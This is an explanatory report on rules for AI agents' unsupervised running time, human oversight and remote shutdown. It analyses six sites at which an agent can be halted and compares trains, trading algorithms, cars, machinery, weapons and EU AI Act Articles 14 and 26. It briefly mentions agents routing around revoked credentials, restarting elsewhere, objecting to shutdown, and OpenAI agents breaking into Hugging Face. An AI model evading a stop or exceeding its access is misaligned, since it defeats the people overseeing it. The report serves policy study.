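# Rules on how long AI systems may run unsupervised, on human oversight and on remote shutdown

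## Three kinds of rule, and the places where an AI agent can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, with limited human supervision. A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. An agent asked to restock a warehouse checks the inventory, compares suppliers, places orders and writes to the suppliers about delivery, and it can do this for hours without anyone watching.

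Lawmakers can respond with three kinds of rule. They can limit unsupervised running time, which is how long a system acts without a person reviewing or approving what it does. They can require human oversight, meaning that people watch a system and can correct, override or interrupt it. They can also require that somebody be able to stop the system. The term "kill switch", used in the title of a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, describes only this third kind. There is little law even on stopping. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found binding requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments.

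### What an agent is made of

An AI agent is built around a model, now usually a large language model, which only produces text. To send an email, the model produces a request, and a separate program reads it and sends the email from an account it has access to. The program then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next request, and this loop repeats until the task ends. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the loop as the most basic infrastructure an agent can have.

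Engineers call the surrounding software a harness or a scaffold, but have not agreed on what each word covers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that connects the model to tools. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an AI agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, calls all of the software "the program". That is enough for legal purposes, because what matters is the point where text turns into action. A model can produce objections to its own shutdown, but the text has no effect unless the program carries out an action. The program is also conventional software, so people can stop it by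 conventional means.

To act on anything outside itself, the program needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service. The program and the model both need servers, often owned by different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and reports that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The company that sells an agent is therefore often a customer of the company that runs the model. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), an OpenAI white paper from late 2023, distinguishes between the company that develops the model, the company that builds and operates the agent on top of it, the user, the operator of the chips, and the outside services the agent deals with.

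The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, sorts the same companies differently. The provider is the firm that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a "many-hands problem" in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The makers of the tools that agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories.

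Suppose a food wholesaler buys a purchasing agent from a software company. The software company pays an AI developer for access to a model, which runs on the developer's servers, and runs the agent's program on servers rented from a cloud company. The wholesaler gives the agent credentials for its email, its bank and its accounts with a dozen suppliers. At seven in the evening, a manager tells the agent to bring stock up to target by morning and goes home. At one in the morning, the agent starts ordering by the case, although the targets count single jars, so a target of 400 jars of jam produces an order for 400 cases.

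The example is invented, but agents have made similar mistakes on a small scale. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, where it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

### Time limits, oversight and stops

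A time limit would stop the wholesaler's agent even if nobody noticed a problem. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the firms operating agents make them "time out" periodically until a person has reviewed and reauthorised them. Under a four-hour limit, the agent halts at eleven, and the bad orders go out only if somebody renews its permission. Under an eight-hour limit, it halts at three, after two hours of bad orders. The rule interrupts good work as readily as bad, and it doesn't limit how much a fast agent can do within the permitted period.

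Human oversight can mean approval before each action, with the program holding every order until the manager approves it. NIST lists approvals for consequential actions among the human oversight controls for agents, and for the wholesaler this arrangement is the most likely to catch the first wrong order. It depends on the manager reading what is on the screen. Shavit and colleagues point out that a person with many decisions to approve must make each one quickly, and they worry that approval could become a rubber stamp. If the manager is asleep, the agent also has to wait until morning to place an order.

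In the other form of oversight, a person watches the agent and can intervene. A night clerk, for example, follows a running list of the agent's actions and interrupts when something looks wrong. The agent works at full speed, but the clerk has to notice in time that 400 cases of jam is a strange quantity. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can do this reliably when agents operate at superhuman speed and several of them interact. They add that supervision is expensive and reduces the benefit of using an agent.

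A requirement that the system can be stopped doesn't ensure that anyone will be there to stop it. The wholesaler's agent could have a stop button with nobody near it until eight in the morning. A night clerk would need a working button to do more than watch the orders go out. A stop can also be automatic. Shavit and colleagues compare automatic shutdowns to the circuit breakers that suspend trading when share prices fall past a threshold. A spending cap that halts the program at, say, $20,000 would have caught the jam. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that someone has to specify the triggering event in advance, and an agent working in unfamiliar situations can go wrong in ways that nobody specified.

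### Being able to stop a system, being allowed to, and having to

The word "stop" covers three things, and different parties often hold them. Stop capability is the technical means to halt a running system. Stop authority is the legal power to halt it or to order someone else to. A stop duty is a company's legal obligation to halt a system in stated circumstances.

An electricity company that supplies a data centre has the capability to stop an agent, because it can cut the current to the servers the agent runs on. But no instrument of AI law in force that Perez surveyed covers the power supply, so none of them authorises or obliges the company to cut the current because an agent is misbehaving.

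Perez's survey gives South Korea as an example of authority without capability. Article 60 of the country's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The agency has no means of halting the service itself, and the article does not oblige it to order a shutdown.

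The EU AI Act can require a company to disable an AI system without giving it the power to do so. The Act's strictest obligations apply to high-risk systems, which fall into categories it lists. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. A provider's duties include corrective action, which may extend to disabling the system. The company that trained the model and still operates it is then no longer the system's provider. It must give the new provider information and technical access, but these are meant for showing compliance with the Act, not for stopping the system. The new provider may therefore have to disable a system that runs on another firm's servers, with no power to make that firm act unless a contract provides it. Gardhouse and colleagues put the start of the high-risk obligations at December 2027 or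 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

All three were present in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department, citing national security, directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The department asserted the authority, the directive imposed the duty, and Anthropic had the capability to cut off access. But the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

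### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies at least six sites at which someone can halt a running agent.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry, use another tool or take another route |
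| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The model, still available to all its other users; the program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, with requests to tools already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Anything that runs elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

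Back at the wholesaler, it is two in the morning, and someone on a supplier's night desk has phoned the manager about the jam. The agent has placed thirty orders. The program has just received the text of a thirty-first and is about to send it. A scheduling service at another company holds a repeat order for five o'clock. The agent has also passed half the supplier list to a second agent, which runs on a separate server.

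If the AI developer cuts off the model's output to the wholesaler's account, the thirty-first order still goes out because the program already has its instruction. The five o'clock order also goes out, since it needs no further text from the model.

The manager can act on the interfaces directly by revoking the credential for a supplier's ordering site. The next order there fails, and the program reports the failure to the model. The model's next output may well be a request to try a different supplier or to place the order by email. If the manager revokes credentials one at a time, the agent may keep switching to those that still work. Revoking them all at once works much better, but requires a list of them.

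Shutting down the program's server ends the loop and is probably the best single move at that hour, though the manager may need the software company or the cloud operator to do it. The second agent keeps running and the scheduled order stays in place, since neither depends on that server. The program may also start again, for instance if the hosting service automatically restarts programs that have gone down.

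The AI developer could instead take the model's servers offline. This overlaps with cutting off the output, and the main practical difference is that every other customer also loses the model because of a problem at one wholesaler. The thirty-first order still goes out. If the software company has set the program to switch to a second developer's model, the loop pauses only briefly.

Nobody can stop the agent through its processors that night. Governments use export controls to decide who may acquire advanced chips, but these controls cannot stop a chip that is already running. Perez discusses proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. This would in effect build a limit on running time into the hardware, and the machine would halt by default instead of running until somebody stopped it. Withholding authorisation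 would be far too crude a response to a purchasing error, because the same chips may be serving many other customers.

Cutting the power to the program's data centre stops everything running there, but the model, the second agent and the scheduling service may all be somewhere else. The cut may also destroy the logs the manager needs to find out what the agent bought.

Perez concludes that no halt at a single site stops an agentic system as a whole. This is true of the wholesaler's agent because it holds many credentials, has delegated work and has left an order with a scheduler. But an agent with one credential and no helpers can do little further damage once someone revokes that credential. How much a single halt stops depends on how far the agent's work has spread by the time anyone acts. Perez also acknowledges that the list of six places is incomplete. When OpenAI's agents broke into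 the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they communicated through a shared software repository, which was another place to intervene.

An orderly stop therefore has to cover several sites and deal with any remaining tasks. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out a procedure for agents under test. A shutdown controller keeps records that the agents cannot modify. When the conditions for stopping are met, it uses the records to find related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access, and then checks for anything that could continue or restart. At the wholesaler, this would stop the second agent and cancel the five o'clock order. The procedure needs reliable records and requires every service involved to support cancellation, which would be hard to arrange with a dozen suppliers and a bank.

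Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also cause problems. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that someone turns off after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. They propose that agents prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen.

None of these measures undoes the thirty orders. Perez lists what remains after a halt at any site: messages sent, orders and payments placed, calendar and database entries, and records changed. *Safe AI Evaluation* also says that shutdown cannot necessarily undo an effect on another organisation's system. Rolling the system back does not solve this, since a rollback needs a clearly defined earlier state to return to, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that for irreversible actions there may be none. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can come to a halt "in a safe state" but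 does not define the phrase. It is therefore hard to say whether the wholesaler's agent is in a safe state when its server is off but 9,600 jars of jam are on their way.

Only a measure that acts before the order goes out, such as approval, a spending cap or a short enough time limit, prevents the loss. Stopping the agent at two o'clock prevents the losses it would have caused at three and four. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but buys a plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The wholesaler may recover some of its money, because the manager can phone suppliers in the morning, but the amount will depend on their cancellation terms.

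## Time limits, supervision duties and stop controls for earlier automated machines

Lawmakers set time limits, supervision duties and stop controls for other machines long before anyone built an AI agent. They required power brakes on trains in the nineteenth century. They have since limited how long a train may run without a response from its driver, how long a trading firm's systems may take to flag a misbehaving program, and how long a driver may look away from the road. They set some limits in seconds and others in distance, repetitions or the length of a mission, and the unit tends to depend on how the machine causes harm.

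### Trains

On many American freight trains of the 1880s, brakemen slowed the train by turning a hand brake on each car. In 1893, the U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*. From 1 January 1898, the Act barred railroads from running an interstate train unless enough of its cars had power brakes for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. The railroad owed $100 for each violation. A U.S. district attorney had to sue once someone lodged verified information about a violation, and the federal railway commission had to report any violation it learned of to the district attorney. The Act also changed who bore the cost of accidents, because a worker injured by an unlawfully equipped train no longer counted as having accepted the danger by staying in the job.

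In 1889, after runaway carriages near Armagh killed about 80 people, Britain passed an Act that let the Board of Trade order railways to fit continuous brakes to their passenger trains. Under the Act, which is still in the Irish Statute Book, the brakes had to work instantly, and both the driver and the guards had to be able to apply them. Perez notes that the brakes also had to apply themselves if the train came apart.

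A response-or-stop device halts a machine if the person in charge doesn't respond within a set interval, so it can stop a train even when the driver has fainted and can't brake. The American version is the alerter. OMB.report's *49 CFR 229* defines it as a device that monitors the engineer's use of the controls and sets off a series of alarms when it detects no change for a set time. If the engineer then neither moves a control nor presses a reset button, the alerter applies the brakes until the train stops.

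The interval depends on speed. The rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, sets the time in seconds at 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour. That is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. Multiplying the time by the speed gives the distance covered, and the speed cancels out:

distance = speed × (2,400 ÷ speed) ÷ 3,600 = two-thirds of a mile

The rule is written in seconds, but it effectively limits distance. At 20 mph or above, a train with an inattentive engineer covers about the same length of track before the alarm, whatever its speed. Distance matters because the track ahead may hold a red signal or another train. The limit is loose because the rule allows an error of ten seconds either way, so a train at 60 mph could travel between half a mile and five-sixths of a mile before the alarm. It also covers more ground during the alarms and the braking. Below 20 mph, a fixed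 interval of roughly two minutes replaces the formula.

Since 2017, every lead locomotive that runs above 25 mph has needed an alerter, except for passenger equipment covered by separate rules. The crew must test the alerter before setting out by letting its timer run out, which applies the brakes. Moving the throttle or sounding the horn or bell resets the timer.

The EU's specification for locomotives and passenger trains, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), requires a device that detects a missing driver after an interval of 5 to 60 seconds, set in a workshop. The railway company chooses the interval and must justify it. A member state can impose a lower maximum only if it can demonstrate that its national level of safety requires one. At 300 km/h, a train on the longest setting travels five kilometres before the device detects a missing driver. Before the interval ends, the driver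 gets a warning and a chance to reset the system. If the driver does not respond, the train must brake fully, and if the ordinary brake does not take hold, the emergency brake must follow.

Under the European rule, holding the same control down for more than 60 seconds also counts as inactivity, so a driver cannot defeat the device by resting a toolbox on the pedal. But the device detects activity, not attention, so a drowsy driver who presses a button every half minute out of habit will keep the train moving.

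Stopping a train immediately isn't always the safest option. Perez writes that the passenger alarm on current British carriages applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to a place where people can get out. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no sign that anyone had noticed, and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but communication with passengers had failed.

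A stopped train can also start moving again, as one did in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. On the evening of 5 July, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. The engineer set too few hand brakes, so the train was held partly by its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and the electrical breakers in the cab, following the railway's instructions. With the locomotive off, the air brakes gradually lost pressure, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

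A response-or-stop device would not have helped here because there was no driver to respond to it. On 23 July Transport Canada ordered railway companies not to leave a locomotive unattended on main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The permitted unsupervised time for those trains is therefore zero, even when they are standing still. Companies also had to secure the cabs of other unattended locomotives against intruders and remove the reverser, the handle that selects the direction of travel. In August the US railway regulator issued a parallel emergency order on securing unattended trains. Perez points out that both governments regulated how crews leave a stopped train, not the decision to stop it.

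### Trading programs

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty trading program lost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed customers' orders. A new type of order reactivated an old function that was still on the eighth server. That function kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders were already complete. Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

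Knight had warnings and could have stopped its system. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but the firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to malfunction too. Staff had no procedure for such an emergency. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, far less than it lost from the fault.

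The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires an investment firm to monitor its trading algorithms in real time throughout the hours in which it sends orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must do this. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost about $850,000. Staff must then respond "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline, including by an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary.

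The firm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. Compliance staff must have either direct access to this function or direct contact at all times with the people who have it. The function can't reverse completed trades. Knight ended its 45 minutes holding billions of dollars of shares it had never meant to buy, and cancelling its open orders would not have undone those purchases.

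A lesser-known provision in the same Regulation comes closest to a limit on unsupervised running. Firms must cap the number of times an algorithm may repeat its strategy. When the algorithm reaches the cap, the system disables it until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Each firm chooses its own cap, so a careless firm could set it too high to matter. But the cap counts repetitions instead of time, so a program that reaches it in two seconds stops then, whereas a time limit could let it keep running.

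### Cars with a driver

Keeping the responsible human attentive is harder in a car that steers itself than on a railway, because the driver has little to do and much less time to react. The version of UN Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, which covers these driver assistance systems, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It also sets a time limit for each step the car must take when the driver's hands leave the wheel or eyes leave the road.

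The table gives the latest time allowed for each response after a driver travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway starts reading a phone, and how far the car will have travelled by then.

| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Show a warning, normally with a sound or vibration | 180 metres |
| 8 | Intensify the warning | 290 metres |
| 13 | Instruct the driver to take back control | 470 metres |
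| 18 | Begin a safe stop | 650 metres |

The time limits for keeping hands off the wheel are longer. The first warning may come after five seconds, or after ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road, and the car may wait up to 20 seconds after that warning before it begins to stop. A car that can change lanes by itself must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane before it stops, where that is possible and safe.

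Several provisions make the timer harder to get around. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. A glance back at the road resets the timer only if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation calls for it, and manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing up briefly. If the car has begun more than one of these safe stops, the system must stay unavailable until the driver next starts the car. This last rule is unusual, since most response-or-stop devices treat each lapse as the first.

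Five seconds may still be too long to look away. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The comparison isn't exact, because those drivers were steering for themselves, while a car under Regulation 171 keeps holding its lane when the driver looks away. But the Dutch Safety Board's 2019 investigation of assisted driving found that some drivers overestimated their systems and disengaged from the task. Such drivers will probably take longer to recover when something goes wrong. The limits may also change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists an April 2026 proposal to amend, among other things, the provisions on detecting a disengaged driver.

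The driver is responsible for how the car is driven, and the manufacturer must demonstrate the monitoring system to the authority that approves the vehicle type. Regulators can also intervene after a car is on sale. Perez reports that the US safety regulator's December 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature was a software update sent to the cars. The update added driver alerts and restrictions, and no car had to be taken off the road.

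### Cars without a driver

Rules that check a driver's eyes and hands cannot apply to a car without a driver. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which its officials expect to enter into force in January 2027. They do not cover assisted driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers will have to supply evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of their safety management, monitor performance continuously and store safety data. The rules thus rely mainly on manufacturers proving beforehand that the car needs no supervisor, rather than on someone supervising each journey.

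China is keeping more of the older approach. Its standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers both robotaxis and cars that rely on a human backup. According to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the standard requires a way to override and deactivate the system, and monitoring of whether the backup driver is ready to take over.

California's rules set response deadlines for companies that operate driverless cars. The state's motor vehicle department adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the emergency provisions to 1 July. A company must answer a call from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency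 officials can also send an electronic order that closes an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. First responders must have access to a manual override, and remote drivers must meet licensing and training standards.

Police in California can now report a driverless car's traffic violation by sending a notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Manufacturers must also report cars that become immobilised, which suggests that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles regards a stationary car as a potential hazard. The strongest sanction is withdrawing a company's permits. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits in October 2023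 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, which halted its driverless operations in the state.

These duties do not require a person to watch each car. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and a newsletter's estimate for Waymo, its American rival, is 43. A car contacts the operator when its software cannot resolve a situation, and follows the operator's advice if the software rates it as safe. The ratios are company practice, not a legal limit, and vary with local conditions. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one operator for every three cars. If all 40 of an operator's cars were in an area that officials had just closed, two minutes would allow three seconds per car. A company could realistically comply only by sending a single command to the whole fleet,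 so in practice the rule requires a fleet-wide stop capability as well as staff.

British law on self-driving cars addresses responsibility more directly than supervision. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), the person in the seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it drives itself. Liability moves to the manufacturer or the software developer. An earlier Act protects the occupant from civil claims, and insurers compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever could best have prevented the harm. Under the 2024 Act, responsibility can return to the human, but only with adequate time or warning. Interface, a policy institute, wants lawmakers to treat AI agents similarly, shifting liability to developers as users lose control. It concedes that this is harder for agents because of the many-hands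 problem, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contribute to an outcome.

### Mobile machines and escalators

EU law ties the operation of driverless forklifts and tractors, which work in a known area, to supervision more tightly than California does for cars. Regulation 2023/1230, the EU's new law on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027 (officially corrected from 14 January). Its annex of safety requirements describes a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery. This function lets a supervisor remotely receive information about the machine, including warnings of dangerous situations that call for intervention. The only remote actions it allows are stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

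In effect, this makes supervision a condition of running, much as the Canadian order forbids leaving a train unattended on main track. The manufacturer must build in the supervisory function. National authorities can make a manufacturer correct, withdraw or recall a machine that falls short, and each member state sets its own penalties. However, an active supervisory function doesn't prove that the supervisor is watching. The Regulation requires a link between person and machine, but not a check that the person is responding, which the railway device provides.

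Perez gives an example of how much it can matter whether bystanders use a stop button. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which anyone could use without permission. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The escalator and the button were the same both times, but one comparison can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response.

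### Weapons

Military rules on autonomous weapons address time more explicitly than most civilian rules, but they do not set a numerical limit. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of the commander and the operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. This resembles a device that stops a machine unless its operator responds, except that the commander sets the time limit for each mission because the weapons vary so much. A ship's defences against missiles may need seconds, while a drone that searches for radar stations may circle for hours.

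The Directive is internal policy, not a statute. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The chain of command enforces the Directive, and no outside body does.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross went further, proposing that governments ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and set binding rules for the rest. These rules would limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, and would require human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon. The argument for limiting duration is that a commander judges an attack by the circumstances known at launch, and the longer the weapon runs, the more likely it is that civilians have moved into the area or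 that the target is no longer a military one. The committee has not proposed a number of hours either.

The UN expert group that worked on a text for the weapons convention's review conference of November 2026 had already agreed on softer wording in its 2023 report, under which states should limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of such a weapon's operation "when necessary". This recognises duration as something to regulate, but it leaves each state to decide when a limit is necessary and how long it should be, so it is hard to see how one state could show that another had breached it.

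### Why these rules could work

The clearest of these rules apply where people or instruments can recognise the hazard, the machine has a safe state to return to, and one operator is responsible for it. The rules differ considerably in how fully they meet each of these conditions.

| Rule | Unit | Who answers | What follows a lapse or breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US train brakes, 1893 | Each unequipped train or locomotive | Railroad | $100 per violation |
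| US alerter | About two-thirds of a mile | Engineer responds; railroad equips | Train brakes; civil penalties for the railroad |
| EU train driver monitoring | 5 to 60 seconds | Driver responds; railway company sets the time | Train brakes |
| Canadian order of 2013 | Any time unattended | Railway company | Prosecution under railway safety law |
| EU trading rules | 5 seconds to an alert; a set number of repetitions | Investment firm | Program disabled at its cap; fines for the firm |
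| UN driver assistance rules | Up to 18 seconds with eyes away | Driver; manufacturer for the design | Car stops; system locks out after repeated lapses |
| California driverless rules | 30 seconds; 2 minutes | Manufacturer | Permit restricted or suspended |
| EU mobile machinery | Continuous link to a supervisor | Manufacturer | Machine cannot run; withdrawal or recall |
| US weapons directive | Mission time frame | Commander and operator | Weapon ends the engagement or waits for input |

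The railway rules come closest to having all three. A train that approaches a red signal without slowing is plainly in danger, and a missing response from the driver is easy to detect. The remedy is nearly always to brake, and the railway company is responsible for the train and its crew. The hazard in trading is less visible, but an unexpected position is a number that software can compare with a limit. Knight's 97 emails suggest that somebody still has to receive that number and recognise it as an alarm.

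Stopping a machine does not always make it safe. Lac-Mégantic showed that even a parked train may need continuous power and attention. The problem is worse in chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can itself cause an explosion or a toxic release. Perez explains that engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance, and commonly design the plant to move towards a safe state if it loses power or a signal. In the United States, only qualified operators may carry out an emergency shutdown. Regulators learned mostly from accidents what a safe state required, one industry at a time.

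Rules on responsibility have worked best where a single company owns the machine and employs the people who run it. They worked less well for driver assistance, where the driver is responsible for a system that the manufacturer designed, and Britain had to pass a new statute to settle who is responsible once the car drives itself. Perez argues that earlier regulation succeeded because it developed around a concrete technology in a single domain. That seems right about trains and escalators, though Britain's statute shows that lawmakers can reassign responsibility when the existing rules no longer fit a machine.

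A wrong order from the wholesaler's agent looks like a correct one. The agent has no defined safe state, and no single operator controls all six sites. The easiest part to copy would be the device that stops a machine unless a person responds, which could be built into an agent's program or into processors that need renewed permission to run. The alerter and the trading cap are probably better models than a limit in hours, because both base the interval on how much the machine can do between human responses. On that basis, the wholesaler's agent would halt after a set number of orders.

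## Human oversight and stopping in European Union law, 2019 to 2026

The EU AI Act requires companies to design some AI systems so that people can supervise and interrupt them, and it gives regulators separate powers to order systems off the market. It sets no limit on how long a system may run, or how much it may do, before a person reviews its work, so it has no equivalent of the railway alerter or the cap on a trading algorithm.

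### From guidelines to statute

In April 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements and described three forms of oversight. A person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it operates, or control its overall use, including by deciding not to use it. The experts thought intervening in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable.

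The guidelines ended with a checklist for developers, which included whether they had provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether the procedure would end the whole process, end part of it or hand control to a person. The second item is still relevant to an agent with work running in several places.

The 2019 guidelines were voluntary. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission suggested making human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI, and gave a stop button in a driverless car as an example. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a stop button, and the final text added that the system must come to a halt "in a safe state". The Act entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse and colleagues note that its preamble still refers to the 2019 guidelines, and that legislators finished the Act before AI agents were in wide use.

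### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems and mainly governs their design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (ordinary business losses are not listed), including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

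The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a recruitment program might hold every rejection until a recruiter approves it, or the provider might instruct the employer to check a sample of rejections each day. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must be able to interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that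 brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its system does not need a particular control. The article requires that an overseer be able to press the stop button, but it does not require anyone to press it in any particular situation. Perez adds that the article leaves open who may stop the system, how to handle a system that evades being stopped, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

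Article 14 requires that oversight be possible throughout the period of use, which is the closest it comes to a rule on time. A regulator could read this to mean that somebody must be available whenever the system runs. On that reading, letting it work through a weekend with nobody on call would be a breach. But the article does not specify how often that person must check the system, so checks every ten minutes and every ten hours could both comply, depending on the risk.

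The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that forbids action without human review. It restricts what the deployer does with a match, not how long the system runs. EU or national law can set the check aside as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so it may be missing in cases where a false match could lead to an arrest.

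### Who may halt a system, and who must

The deployer has the most direct duty to stop using an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system as its instructions for use describe. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay.

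That threshold is fairly low, since the deployer needs only a reason to think that a risk may arise. The duty also falls on the party that can stop the system. But it depends on somebody noticing the problem, and it sets no time limit for raising an alert like the five seconds allowed for a trading firm's monitoring.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a larger gap. In their reading, the provider must design oversight measures and describe them to the deployer, but the deployer does not have to put them into practice. However, Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use and leaves them free to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This wording seems to assume that deployers will implement the measures, so a court may need to settle the point.

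Article 26 also sets a rare deadline for police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect. They must ask a judge, or an authority whose decisions a court can review, for permission either beforehand or no more than 48 hours later. If permission is refused, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. The deadline applies to the request for permission, not to how long the software can run.

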